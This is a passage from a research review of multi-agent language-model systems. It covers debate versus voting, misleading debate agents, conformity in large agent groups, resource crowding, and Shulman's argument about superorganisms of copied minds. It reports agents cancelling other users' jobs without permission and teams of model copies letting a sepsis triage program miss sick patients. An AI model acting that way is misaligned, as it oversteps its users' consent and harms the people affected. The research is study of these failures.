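Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They combined Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in various teams, and accuracy generally settled near the harmonic mean of the members' scores. This mean gives more weight to low values, so for scores of 80 and 50 it is about 62, while the ordinary average is 65. The mixed teams usually did worse than Qwen, the strongest member. Yang and colleagues suggest that the strongest model could usually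 solve the problems that the weaker ones could, so the others had little to add.

In another procedure, Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer separately, and a model then writes a final answer based on theirs. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues replaced the different models with repeated answers from the strongest one, which they call Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions, Self-MoA scored 6.6 points higher than the mixture. They found that mixing models often lowered the average quality of the answers, and that the final result was sensitive to that quality. A mixed team can therefore find it hard to outperform copies of a strong model, even though the copies share more mistakes.

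### Does the discussion itself help?

Comparisons between teams don't show how much of a team's success comes from discussion and how much from having several answers. PACE examines this by reanalysing nine studies covering 516 multi-agent set-ups. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than a vote over repeated answers or a single agent with a matched budget. They scored no higher in 74% of these comparisons.

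Whether a multi-agent system showed an advantage often depended on the baseline. In 123 comparisons, the system beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote over repeated answers. In 53 of these, the system did not beat the vote.

These averages describe only the nine studies, not the whole field. Six set out to check claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, and Zhang and colleagues' study alone supplies 180 of the 516 set-ups. The gap was much smaller, at 1.2 points, in the two studies that enforced a shared limit on resources.

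Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but all five debating agents ended up with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

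Li and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up during the debate but did not become the final answer.

In their benchmark results, however, standard debate had a higher average on text questions than a vote over five answers for four of the five models tested. The largest gain was 1.3 points. Debate also used more computation, since it generated six answers per question instead of five and required the extra reading.

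### The argument that debate only reshuffles beliefs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why discussion might add little, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the argument. In the model, each agent has some belief in each possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of its total belief. When the agent reads other agents' answers, it adds some belief to each answer it sees.

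Let *S* be the agent's total belief and *p* the share it gives to the right answer. It reads *n* answers, gives each a weight *w*, and the agents that wrote them are right with average probability *p̄*. Its expected probability of being right in the next round is then

$$\frac{Sp+wn\bar p}{S+wn}$$

If the other agents are as accurate as this one, *p̄* equals *p* and the expression equals *p*. Suppose an agent has 10 units of belief, 6 of them in the right answer, and adds one unit for each of two answers it reads. If the others are also right 60% of the time, it will on average add 1.2 units to the right answer, giving it 7.2 units out of 12, which is still 60%. The agent may become more or less accurate in any particular debate, but these changes cancel out on average, which makes the process a martingale.

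A vote among the agents can still be more accurate than any one of them, but they could have held that vote before the discussion. A later vote may even be less accurate, because agents that have influenced one another are more likely to share a mistake. Choi and colleagues' own results fit this account. According to PACE, their single agents averaged 67.0% over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a vote among five agents averaged 74.7%. The average fell to 71.5% when the same five agents went on to debate.

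The argument makes three important assumptions. The first is that agents count the answers they read but do not judge the reasoning behind them. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting an agent add *m* units of belief based on its own checking. If the right answer receives δ units more than its current share *p* would predict, the agent's expected probability of being right rises to

$$p+\frac{\delta}{S+m+wn}$$

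In the example, suppose the agent adds two units from its own checking, and 80% of this goes to the right answer on average. Then δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the agent's accuracy rises from 60% to about 63%. Later rounds raise accuracy less because *S* keeps growing. Liu and colleagues trained models to choose between conflicting solutions to the same problem, and these models did better in debates.

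The second assumption is that the agents are equally accurate on average, which is usually false in a mixed team. But debate does not improve a team's average accuracy just because its members differ in accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and two are right 50% of the time, and each has 10 units of belief and reads the other two. By the first formula, the strong agent's expected accuracy falls to 75% and each weak agent's rises to 52.5%, so the team's average stays at 60%. The average rises only if the strong agent is harder to sway than the weak ones. If it had 30 units of belief, its accuracy would fall only to about 78%, and the team's average would rise to 61%.

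The third assumption is that the agents choose from a fixed list of answers. This suits a multiple-choice test, but not a task in which agents can improve a draft.

### Mixed teams that vote

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether a mixed team should vote without debating. Each of the 80 teams had three different open-weight models, all fairly small, and answered questions in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. For comparison, the researchers held a vote over nine separate answers from the same models, three from each.

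The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). The difference was similar on a second set of questions. Teams of four models, with one model used twice, did about equally well with either method.

The discussions did improve on the agents' first answers. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, voting accuracy rose from 84.6% after the first round to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds added nothing. Mixed teams also overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. These results go against the simplest version of Choi and colleagues' argument and suggest that agents either recognised better reasoning or deferred to members that were harder to sway. But collecting more separate answers worked at least as well, and the same-model debates in this study used 3.4 times as many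 tokens as votes over the same number of answers.

A technical problem initially made debate look worse than it was. Some models wrote such long reasoning that the transcript filled the available space, leaving no room for a final answer. In one comparison of same-model teams, fixing this reduced debate's deficit relative to voting from 1.8 points to almost zero.

The accuracy of a mixed team depended mostly on its members' ability. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0%, and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Variety had no clear benefit once the researchers took ability into account.

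Mixing was most useful when no strong model was available. In 19 combinations of team and task, all on knowledge questions, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member's solo score by at least 10 points. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. Some of this gain probably came from having more answers, since the solo score was based on a single answer. Across all the models in the study, a vote over nine answers from one model beat a single answer by about 7 points on general knowledge and 8 on common sense.

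### Panels with a bad member

Most of these studies assume that every agent is trying to give the right answer. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of three agents is trying to mislead the others. They gave this agent a plausible wrong answer and told it to argue for that answer confidently, without checking it or expressing doubt.

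The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent had switched to a wrong answer after five rounds, on questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first. They compared a panel of three honest copies with a panel in which one copy was misleading. They then kept the misleading copy but replaced one honest copy with an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family.

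| Original model and test | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one misleading | One honest copy, one misleading, one honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, difficult mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, difficult mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In all three settings, the panel with a different model lost fewer correct answers than the panel in which both honest agents were copies. In difficult mathematics, it even lost fewer than the panel with no misleading agent.

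Some of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b itself rather than from better resistance among the original agents. The last column counts it as one of the honest agents, and it rarely abandons a correct answer. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of adding a different model from that of adding a more capable one, since no panel gained a stronger model from the original family.

A different model is also a risk if it misleads the other agents. Nilayam and colleagues replaced one of three honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b, which was honest in some panels and misleading in others. The honest agents' final accuracy was 42% in the all-Llama panel, 71% when gpt-oss-120b was honest (a gain of 29 points) and 22% when it was misleading (a loss of 20). On these figures, the replacement would raise expected accuracy as long as the chance that gpt-oss-120b was misleading stayed below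 29/49, or about 59%.

The researchers' own measure gives a much more favourable break-even point, about 98%. It covers only the first exchange, and is the share of honest agents' answer changes that led to a wrong answer. In the all-Llama panel, this share was already 89% before a misleading agent joined, so it had little room to rise.

### Variety of ideas

For tasks such as proposing research ideas, many different answers may be more useful than one agreed answer. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that debate improved the quality of ideas but made them less varied, even among different models. In one test, teams of five models of similar size, each from a different family, proposed scientific ideas and solved practical problems with a limited set of objects.

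In the simplest method, the five agents wrote separate drafts and a judge model picked the best. In the standard debate, the agents revised their drafts over two more rounds before the judge chose. The researchers repeated the process for each prompt and measured how much the final outputs differed within sets of five runs. Their variety score is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set, from 1 if all five outputs are the same to 5 if they are completely different.

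| Method | Quality, scientific ideas | Variety, scientific ideas | Quality, practical problems | Variety, practical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drafts | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Standard debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Debate designed to preserve variety | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

The last method gives each agent a different way of thinking, such as reasoning by analogy, and shows it only the two drafts least like its own. It produced more varied ideas than separate drafts while keeping most of the improvement in quality. But the variety sometimes came from ignoring the task. When asked how to carry an antique lamp home with a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, one agent team wrote a philosophical reflection instead of a plan.

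The gains in quality are consistent with Choi and colleagues' argument, which applies to agents choosing from a fixed list, because these agents could improve their drafts. In a same-model test with scientific ideas, quality rose from 69.9 after one round of revision to 78.0 after five, while variety kept falling. A language model assigned the quality scores, though in a separate check it agreed with the majority of three human raters in 81% of comparisons. The debates also used more computing than the separate drafts, which may explain some of the improvement.

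### When mixing pays

For questions with one right answer, the other members have to be nearly as good as the best one. In a team of three, the majority differs from the best member only when the other two agree against it. Mixing pays if they are right more often than wrong when that happens. Suppose the best member is right with probability *b*, the other two are each right with probability *x*, and all their mistakes are independent. The team then beats its best member only if

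$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^2>\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If the best member is right 90% of the time, the others must each be right more than 75% of the time. They have to be better still if they tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

Combining models that make different mistakes does not necessarily make a vote more accurate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the agents' errors fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points. If one model is clearly the best, it is safer to ask that model several times and take a vote among its answers. Mixing models is more promising when several are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best.

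The case for debate is stronger when agents have different information, even if they all run the same model. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. Each saw only part of the evidence, and the part they all saw favoured a wrong candidate. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating, compared with 1.0% when they voted using almost as many tokens. Both results were below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time, so debate is a poor substitute for giving one agent everything where that is possible.

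A reliable way to check answers can also make a team more useful. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AgentVerse teams running GPT-4o-mini scored 85.6% on a programming test, compared with 78.1% for a single agent reasoning step by step. Unlike the single agent, the teams could run their programs and see the results, so their advantage may have come from testing rather than teamwork.

When one member may be compromised, or when the aim is a wide range of ideas, a different model can be worth including even if it does not raise average accuracy. This assumes that the model is trustworthy and that the discussion does not pull every member towards the same answer.

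## Large groups of agents: consensus and competition for resources

Discussion that pulls every agent towards the same view can help a group agree without a leader. This is useful when the group only needs to settle on something, but it can lead to a worse answer when the question has a right one. Most experiments with larger groups of language models have used copies of one model. They suggest that large groups can reach agreement, but that what they agree on can be arbitrary, and that agreement does harm when agents have to share a limited resource.

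### How large a group can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured this pull in ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). All the agents in a group ran the same model. Half started with one of two meaningless opinions and half with the other. A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it all the others' current opinions, and asked which of the two opinions it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing.

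If *N*<sub>A</sub> of the *N* agents support the first opinion and *N*<sub>B</sub> support the second, the group's lean is *m* = (*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>)/*N*. In groups of 50, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of a group supports the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With β at 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses the first opinion half the time. With β at 1, it does so 60% of the time, which only preserves the existing split. With β at 3, it does so 77% of the time, so the majority grows.

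Complete agreement usually takes a β well above 1, because agents still dissent occasionally. When everyone holds the same opinion, an agent that chooses again switches with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2β</sup>. If all *N* agents chose again, about *Ne*<sup>−2β</sup> of them would switch, and this number is below one only if

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from equations that physicists use for magnets. The threshold rises with group size, from about 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, whereas the measured β of most models fell as groups grew. The largest group that can agree in a reasonable time is the one at which β equals the threshold.

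That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers divided them by opinion and let each group try again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so these numbers are not limits for current models. More capable models generally had higher limits, which suggests that current ones could agree in larger groups. The task was also very simple. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results reveal one basic requirement for cooperation but do not prove that agents can handle complicated joint work.

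The formula does not require the agents to be copies. A mixed group should also reach consensus if all its members strongly follow the majority, but De Marzo and colleagues did not test one.

### How a group of copies can acquire a bias

De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless letters as opinions and randomly swapped them, because models tend to prefer some names to others, such as "yes" to "no". In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the options carry associations. All the agents in a group ran the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B.

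In their game, the program repeatedly draws two agents at random, and each names one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. If an agent expects its partner to say the first word with probability *q*, saying that word earns an average of

$$100q-50(1-q)=150q-50$$

When *q* is above ½, this is better than saying the second word, so a slight difference in what agents expect can change what they say. To simulate large groups with less compute, the researchers recorded each model's probability of saying each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

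Without any memories, GPT-4o had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents had a preference that grew with the size of the group.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A small group settles on a word mostly by chance. Whichever word comes up more often in the first few encounters soon fills most agents' memories. In a large group, such accidents average out, and the outcome depends on any slight imbalance in how the model responds to a mixed history. For example, a model with no initial preference may switch to one word slightly more readily than to the other after a failed match. Over thousands of encounters, this imbalance pushes the group toward the same word every time.

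Interaction can also magnify a preference or reverse it. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would suggest. Individual Llama agents also preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depends on the model. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

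Flint and colleagues call these effects misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group chooses, not a conflict with human values. Testing one agent, or even a group of ten, may not reveal what a thousand copies will do.

Larger groups generally agreed more predictably in this game, whereas in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, groups stopped reaching agreement once they were large enough. This may be because Flint and colleagues' agents learn only what their recent partners said, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents see the whole group's opinions at once. Large groups of Llama agents sometimes failed to agree even in the word game, for example with "old" and "young".

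A group can also keep an opinion after the agents that caused it have left. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers added stubborn agents that always supported one opinion to a group of 50 ordinary agents, and later removed them. With enough stubborn agents, the group adopted their opinion and kept it after the removal. Two groups with the same current members can therefore hold opposite opinions if their past members differed.

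### When copies crowd onto the same option

Agreement is a problem when a resource can serve only some of the agents. In the El Farol bar problem, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full. If everyone predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is packed. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) states that, in a simplified version of this problem, agents that all predict the same way are usually expected to either fall into repeating cycles or use the capacity badly.

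Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested groups that each ran one current model. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A had recently recovered from a failure, and although the official status report still listed it as down, every agent saw a record of a job that had succeeded there. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

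$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2)$$

The nine agents would complete eight jobs if seven chose server A and two chose server B, but only six if all nine chose A. Agents with identical information cannot reliably divide themselves between the servers, for the same reason that two copies cannot reliably split roles. The best they can do is for each to choose A independently with a probability of about 74%, which completes 7.4 jobs on average.

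Groups running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 fell well short of this. Nearly all their agents chose A, and the groups completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 68% of its jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.9.

The researchers then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The two conditions used the same numbers overall. Sol completed 5.1 jobs with a shared number and 7.3 with different numbers, and Gemini completed 5.5 and 7.3. Agents chose A about equally often in both conditions, so the gain came from differences within each group. Haiku agents ignored the numbers and all kept choosing A.

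Mixing models could also introduce such differences, but only if the models tend to choose different options. Haiku and Sol both always chose A, so a group that combined them would still have completed six jobs. Six Haiku agents and three Gemini agents would complete about 7.7 jobs on average if each model behaved as it did in its own group.

Crowding is also harmless when the chosen resource has enough capacity. When only six jobs were waiting, every Haiku agent still chose A, and A could process all six.

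In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) mixed two models, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, 11 agents chose one of two sides. Those on the less popular side gained a point and the rest lost one. All the agents could see which side had won the last three rounds.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Average points per round, Pro | Average points per round, Flash-Lite |
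|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

At most five agents can win a round, so the group always loses points overall. If every agent chose by coin toss, each would lose about 0.25 points per round. A group of Flash-Lite agents did about as well as coin tossing, while a group of Pro agents did clearly worse because their choices tended to coincide. A single Pro agent seemed to have an advantage over the weaker model, but six of them mostly hindered one another.

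In the group with six Pro agents, the average loss over all 11 agents was about 0.31, which was better than in the all-Pro group but worse than in the all-Flash-Lite group. How much copies crowd together depends on the model, and two copies of a fairly erratic model may get in each other's way less than two copies of a consistent one. This small pilot had only one to three runs of each group, so the advantage of the single Pro agent could be due to chance.

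### Why diversity increased overload in one study

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) seems to contradict the expectation that identical agents crowd onto the same resource. Groups of different models overloaded a scarce resource more often than a baseline of identical agents did, but overloaded a plentiful one less often.

In each round, seven agents decided whether to try to use a resource with room for *C* of them. If more than *C* tried, the resource was overloaded. The mixed groups used six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with GPT-2 used twice. Each model forecast demand from recent rounds, and a program converted the forecast into the probability that there would be room. Each agent had a setting that made it more likely to follow its model's forecast or to do the opposite. In the most elaborate version, agents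 adjusted this setting as they gained or lost points, and tended to join others with similar settings.

These agents usually formed two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. Members of a bloc tend to act together, so the outcome depends largely on whether a bloc fits. A bloc of three causes an overload if there is room for only two, while room for four fits one bloc and the remaining agent as the opposing bloc stays away. Demand stayed around three or four agents regardless of capacity, so when there was plenty of room, overload nearly disappeared but some room went unused.

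Johnson calculated the baseline for identical agents, without running a language model, by assuming that each agent tries to use the resource independently with probability *C*/7. Demand then equals capacity on average, so the agents overshoot fairly often at any capacity. They overload the resource in about 26% of rounds when it has room for one agent, 32% when it has room for two, and 36% when it has room for five. By comparison, the mixed groups that formed blocs overloaded a resource with room for one in 91.5% of rounds.

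Copies of a language model do not usually behave like independent coin tosses, as the server experiment shows. Johnson also gave the coin-tossing agents a probability that matched the capacity, which the agents in the mixed groups never learned. His calculation for identical models that also learn from their results is a closer match for real copies. These models can form a single herd of seven, and they did worst of all when the resource was scarce.

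The sizes of the blocs explain why. If blocs act independently of one another, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of their squared sizes:

$$3^2+3^2+1^2=19\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 7^2=49$$

Splitting a herd into blocs makes demand steadier, and splitting it into seven independent agents makes it steadier still, with a sum of 7. The study therefore supports the usual expectation about crowding more than its headline result suggests. A mix of models can be worse than agents that choose independently, but better than copies whose choices move together. Johnson did not run groups of real copies to check this, and his models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

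### Safety problems that no agent owns

A group of copies can also fail when its members share a goal and have divided the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model. In each team, one agent managed the project, splitting the job into eight parts and giving each to a different programmer.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would average $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

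Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that a team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

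The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents leave a problem to others because it is not clearly their own. Programmers who were each responsible for only one part of the program were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it missed sick patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained less of the gap in the news recommender.

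Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did group chats or reviews of one another's work. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. As with the servers, treating one copy differently helped more than giving every copy the same extra instruction.

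### Separate agents for separate users

Agents that act for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. All the agents in a team ran the same model.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small to run all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total.

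| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams also had more idle members. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%.

Agents running the same model still acted against one another. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so it may have helped the group but hurt particular users.

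Conflicting interests were only part of the difficulty, because the single agent also had everyone's information. Results from a medical clinic with a full calendar, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced, give some idea of how much this mattered. When each patient explained everything in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases and a single agent in 96.8%. When the same facts arrived over several calls, the success rate fell to 56.9% for teams but only to 92.6% for the single agent.

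Clearer instructions helped in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers such as relatives, and book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5%. A single agent without those instructions succeeded in 84.3%.

Shared food orders and travel bookings needed a different remedy. Agents often completed an order before reading messages about what another user wanted. When the researchers reran failed orders by Opus 5 teams, 45.5% honoured the user's request without any changes, compared with 73.1% when the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, because that agent could still place the order too early.

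## The claim that copies form more unified collectives

Copies of one model serving different users sometimes cancelled one another's jobs, so running the same weights did not give them a common aim. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would eventually give copied minds a common aim, because groups with one would displace groups without one. He was writing about brain emulations, hypothetical software that reproduces a particular human brain's behaviour closely enough to do that person's work.

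### Shulman's argument

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. His argument starts from the fact that an emulation is software, so whoever runs it can save it, copy it and delete the copies at little cost.

Much of the gain comes from deleting copies. People work far better at some times than at others, so a firm could save an emulation when it was rested and attentive, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A firm could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. A member of a superorganism would accept this treatment, but an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would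 try to escape it.

Shulman offers several reasons why a mind might accept being deleted and replaced with a saved copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On such a view, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before may be no worse than making it forget an evening. Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would want them to care about one another. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares about them equally, A's wishes are best served when B and C also care equally about each other.

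Copies may still develop different values as they have different experiences. Shulman proposes testing a saved version thoroughly, running each copy for a limited time, and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the same version. His superorganisms therefore depend on regular resetting as well as copying.

Competition then favours these groups. While emulations earn more than they cost to run, their owners have a reason to make more copies, which pushes wages down towards the price of computing. A lineage that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to run. A government could ban such practices, but Shulman expects that economies of emulations might double within weeks, so a country with a ban could quickly fall behind one without.

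He also gives a military example in which a first strike would completely destroy an enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware, so it would be much more willing to attack.

Shulman sees both dangers and benefits in this unity. Copies of one trusted version could staff a whole army or police force, which might uphold a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Rival states could also enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Resetting the inspectors regularly would stop them from carrying military secrets home.

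### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that workers copied from the same trained emulation would find it easier to share values and so could coordinate "a bit better", but he doubted that this would lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

One reason is that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its computing. Accepting such a contract requires much less of an emulation than devotion to a group does. Emulations would also need property rights to protect them from the copies of other emulations, and once those rights exist, applying them among copies of the same emulation would take little extra effort.

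Hanson also thinks maintaining shared values takes a lot of resources. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, whereas he suspects Shulman pictures them as a small file that every part of a large system can easily store. Parts of a system that adapt to different local conditions may develop different values, and detecting and correcting these changes could take substantial resources. Hanson points out that both evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty mostly on small scales, such as in a team or a firm, and much less across a nation.

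Repeatedly resetting copies to a single version discards what the others have learned. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine their knowledge in one version. The version that is best on average may also be worse at each task than a specialist in that task.

Shulman and Hanson therefore disagree largely about relative costs. Shulman expects resetting to be cheap and legal enforcement to be difficult, particularly against people who copy emulations without permission. Hanson expects enforcement to be cheap and uniformity to be expensive.

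Language models fit parts of both accounts. Developers can start any number of sessions from the same weights, as Shulman's argument requires, but a new session lacks what earlier ones learned unless someone passes it on. Hanson also says that minds with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, and the Hanabi agents from separate training runs did coordinate badly.

### What relatedness does in biology

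Shulman compares emulation superorganisms with multicellular bodies and insect colonies. The standard explanation of why members of such groups help one another is Hamilton's rule. Evolution favours an act that is costly to the helper when

$$rb>c$$

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 for a clone, ½ for a full sibling, ¼ for a half-sibling and 0 for an unrelated individual.

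Suppose an act leaves the helper with two fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. Between full siblings, *rb* is 1.5, less than the two offspring lost, so evolution does not favour the act. Between clones, *rb* is 3, so it does. When *r* is 1, the rule reduces to *b* > *c*, and evolution favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. The group as a whole gains under the same condition, so the interests of the individual and the group coincide.

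West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, explain why a unified organism needs more than members that help one another. Consider an insect that can either help its mother raise *B* more offspring or raise *C* of its own. It does better by helping if

$$r_{\text{siblings}}B>r_{\text{own}}C$$

If the parents mate only with each other, the insect is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring (*r* = ½ for both), so it does best by choosing whichever option produces more offspring, which is also best for the colony. If each of the mother's offspring has a different father, the siblings are half-siblings with an *r* of ¼, and helping is the better choice for the insect only when *B* is more than twice *C*. An insect that could raise either three half-siblings or two offspring of its own would do better by breeding, even though helping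 would be better for the colony.

A large enough benefit would make this insect help too, but the conflict would return whenever the benefit was smaller. West and colleagues therefore conclude that greater benefits cannot make up for lower relatedness when a new kind of organism evolves. They note that colonies whose members cannot reproduce alone have evolved only where parents mated for life or reproduced asexually.

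Even when a group's members are related, West and colleagues count it as an organism only if the members are mutually dependent, meaning they can reproduce only as part of the group. Social aphids have very little conflict, but their queens can breed without the soldiers, so the colony does not count as an organism.

Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, compared 139 species from 14 lineages that became multicellular independently. In seven of the ten lineages whose groups form by cell division, the cells came to live only as part of a body. This never happened in the other four lineages, whose groups form when separate cells gather together, and Howe and colleagues' study found the same pattern. Habitat makes the comparison less clear, because all eight lineages that originated in water form groups by division, and all four that form groups by gathering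 originated on land.

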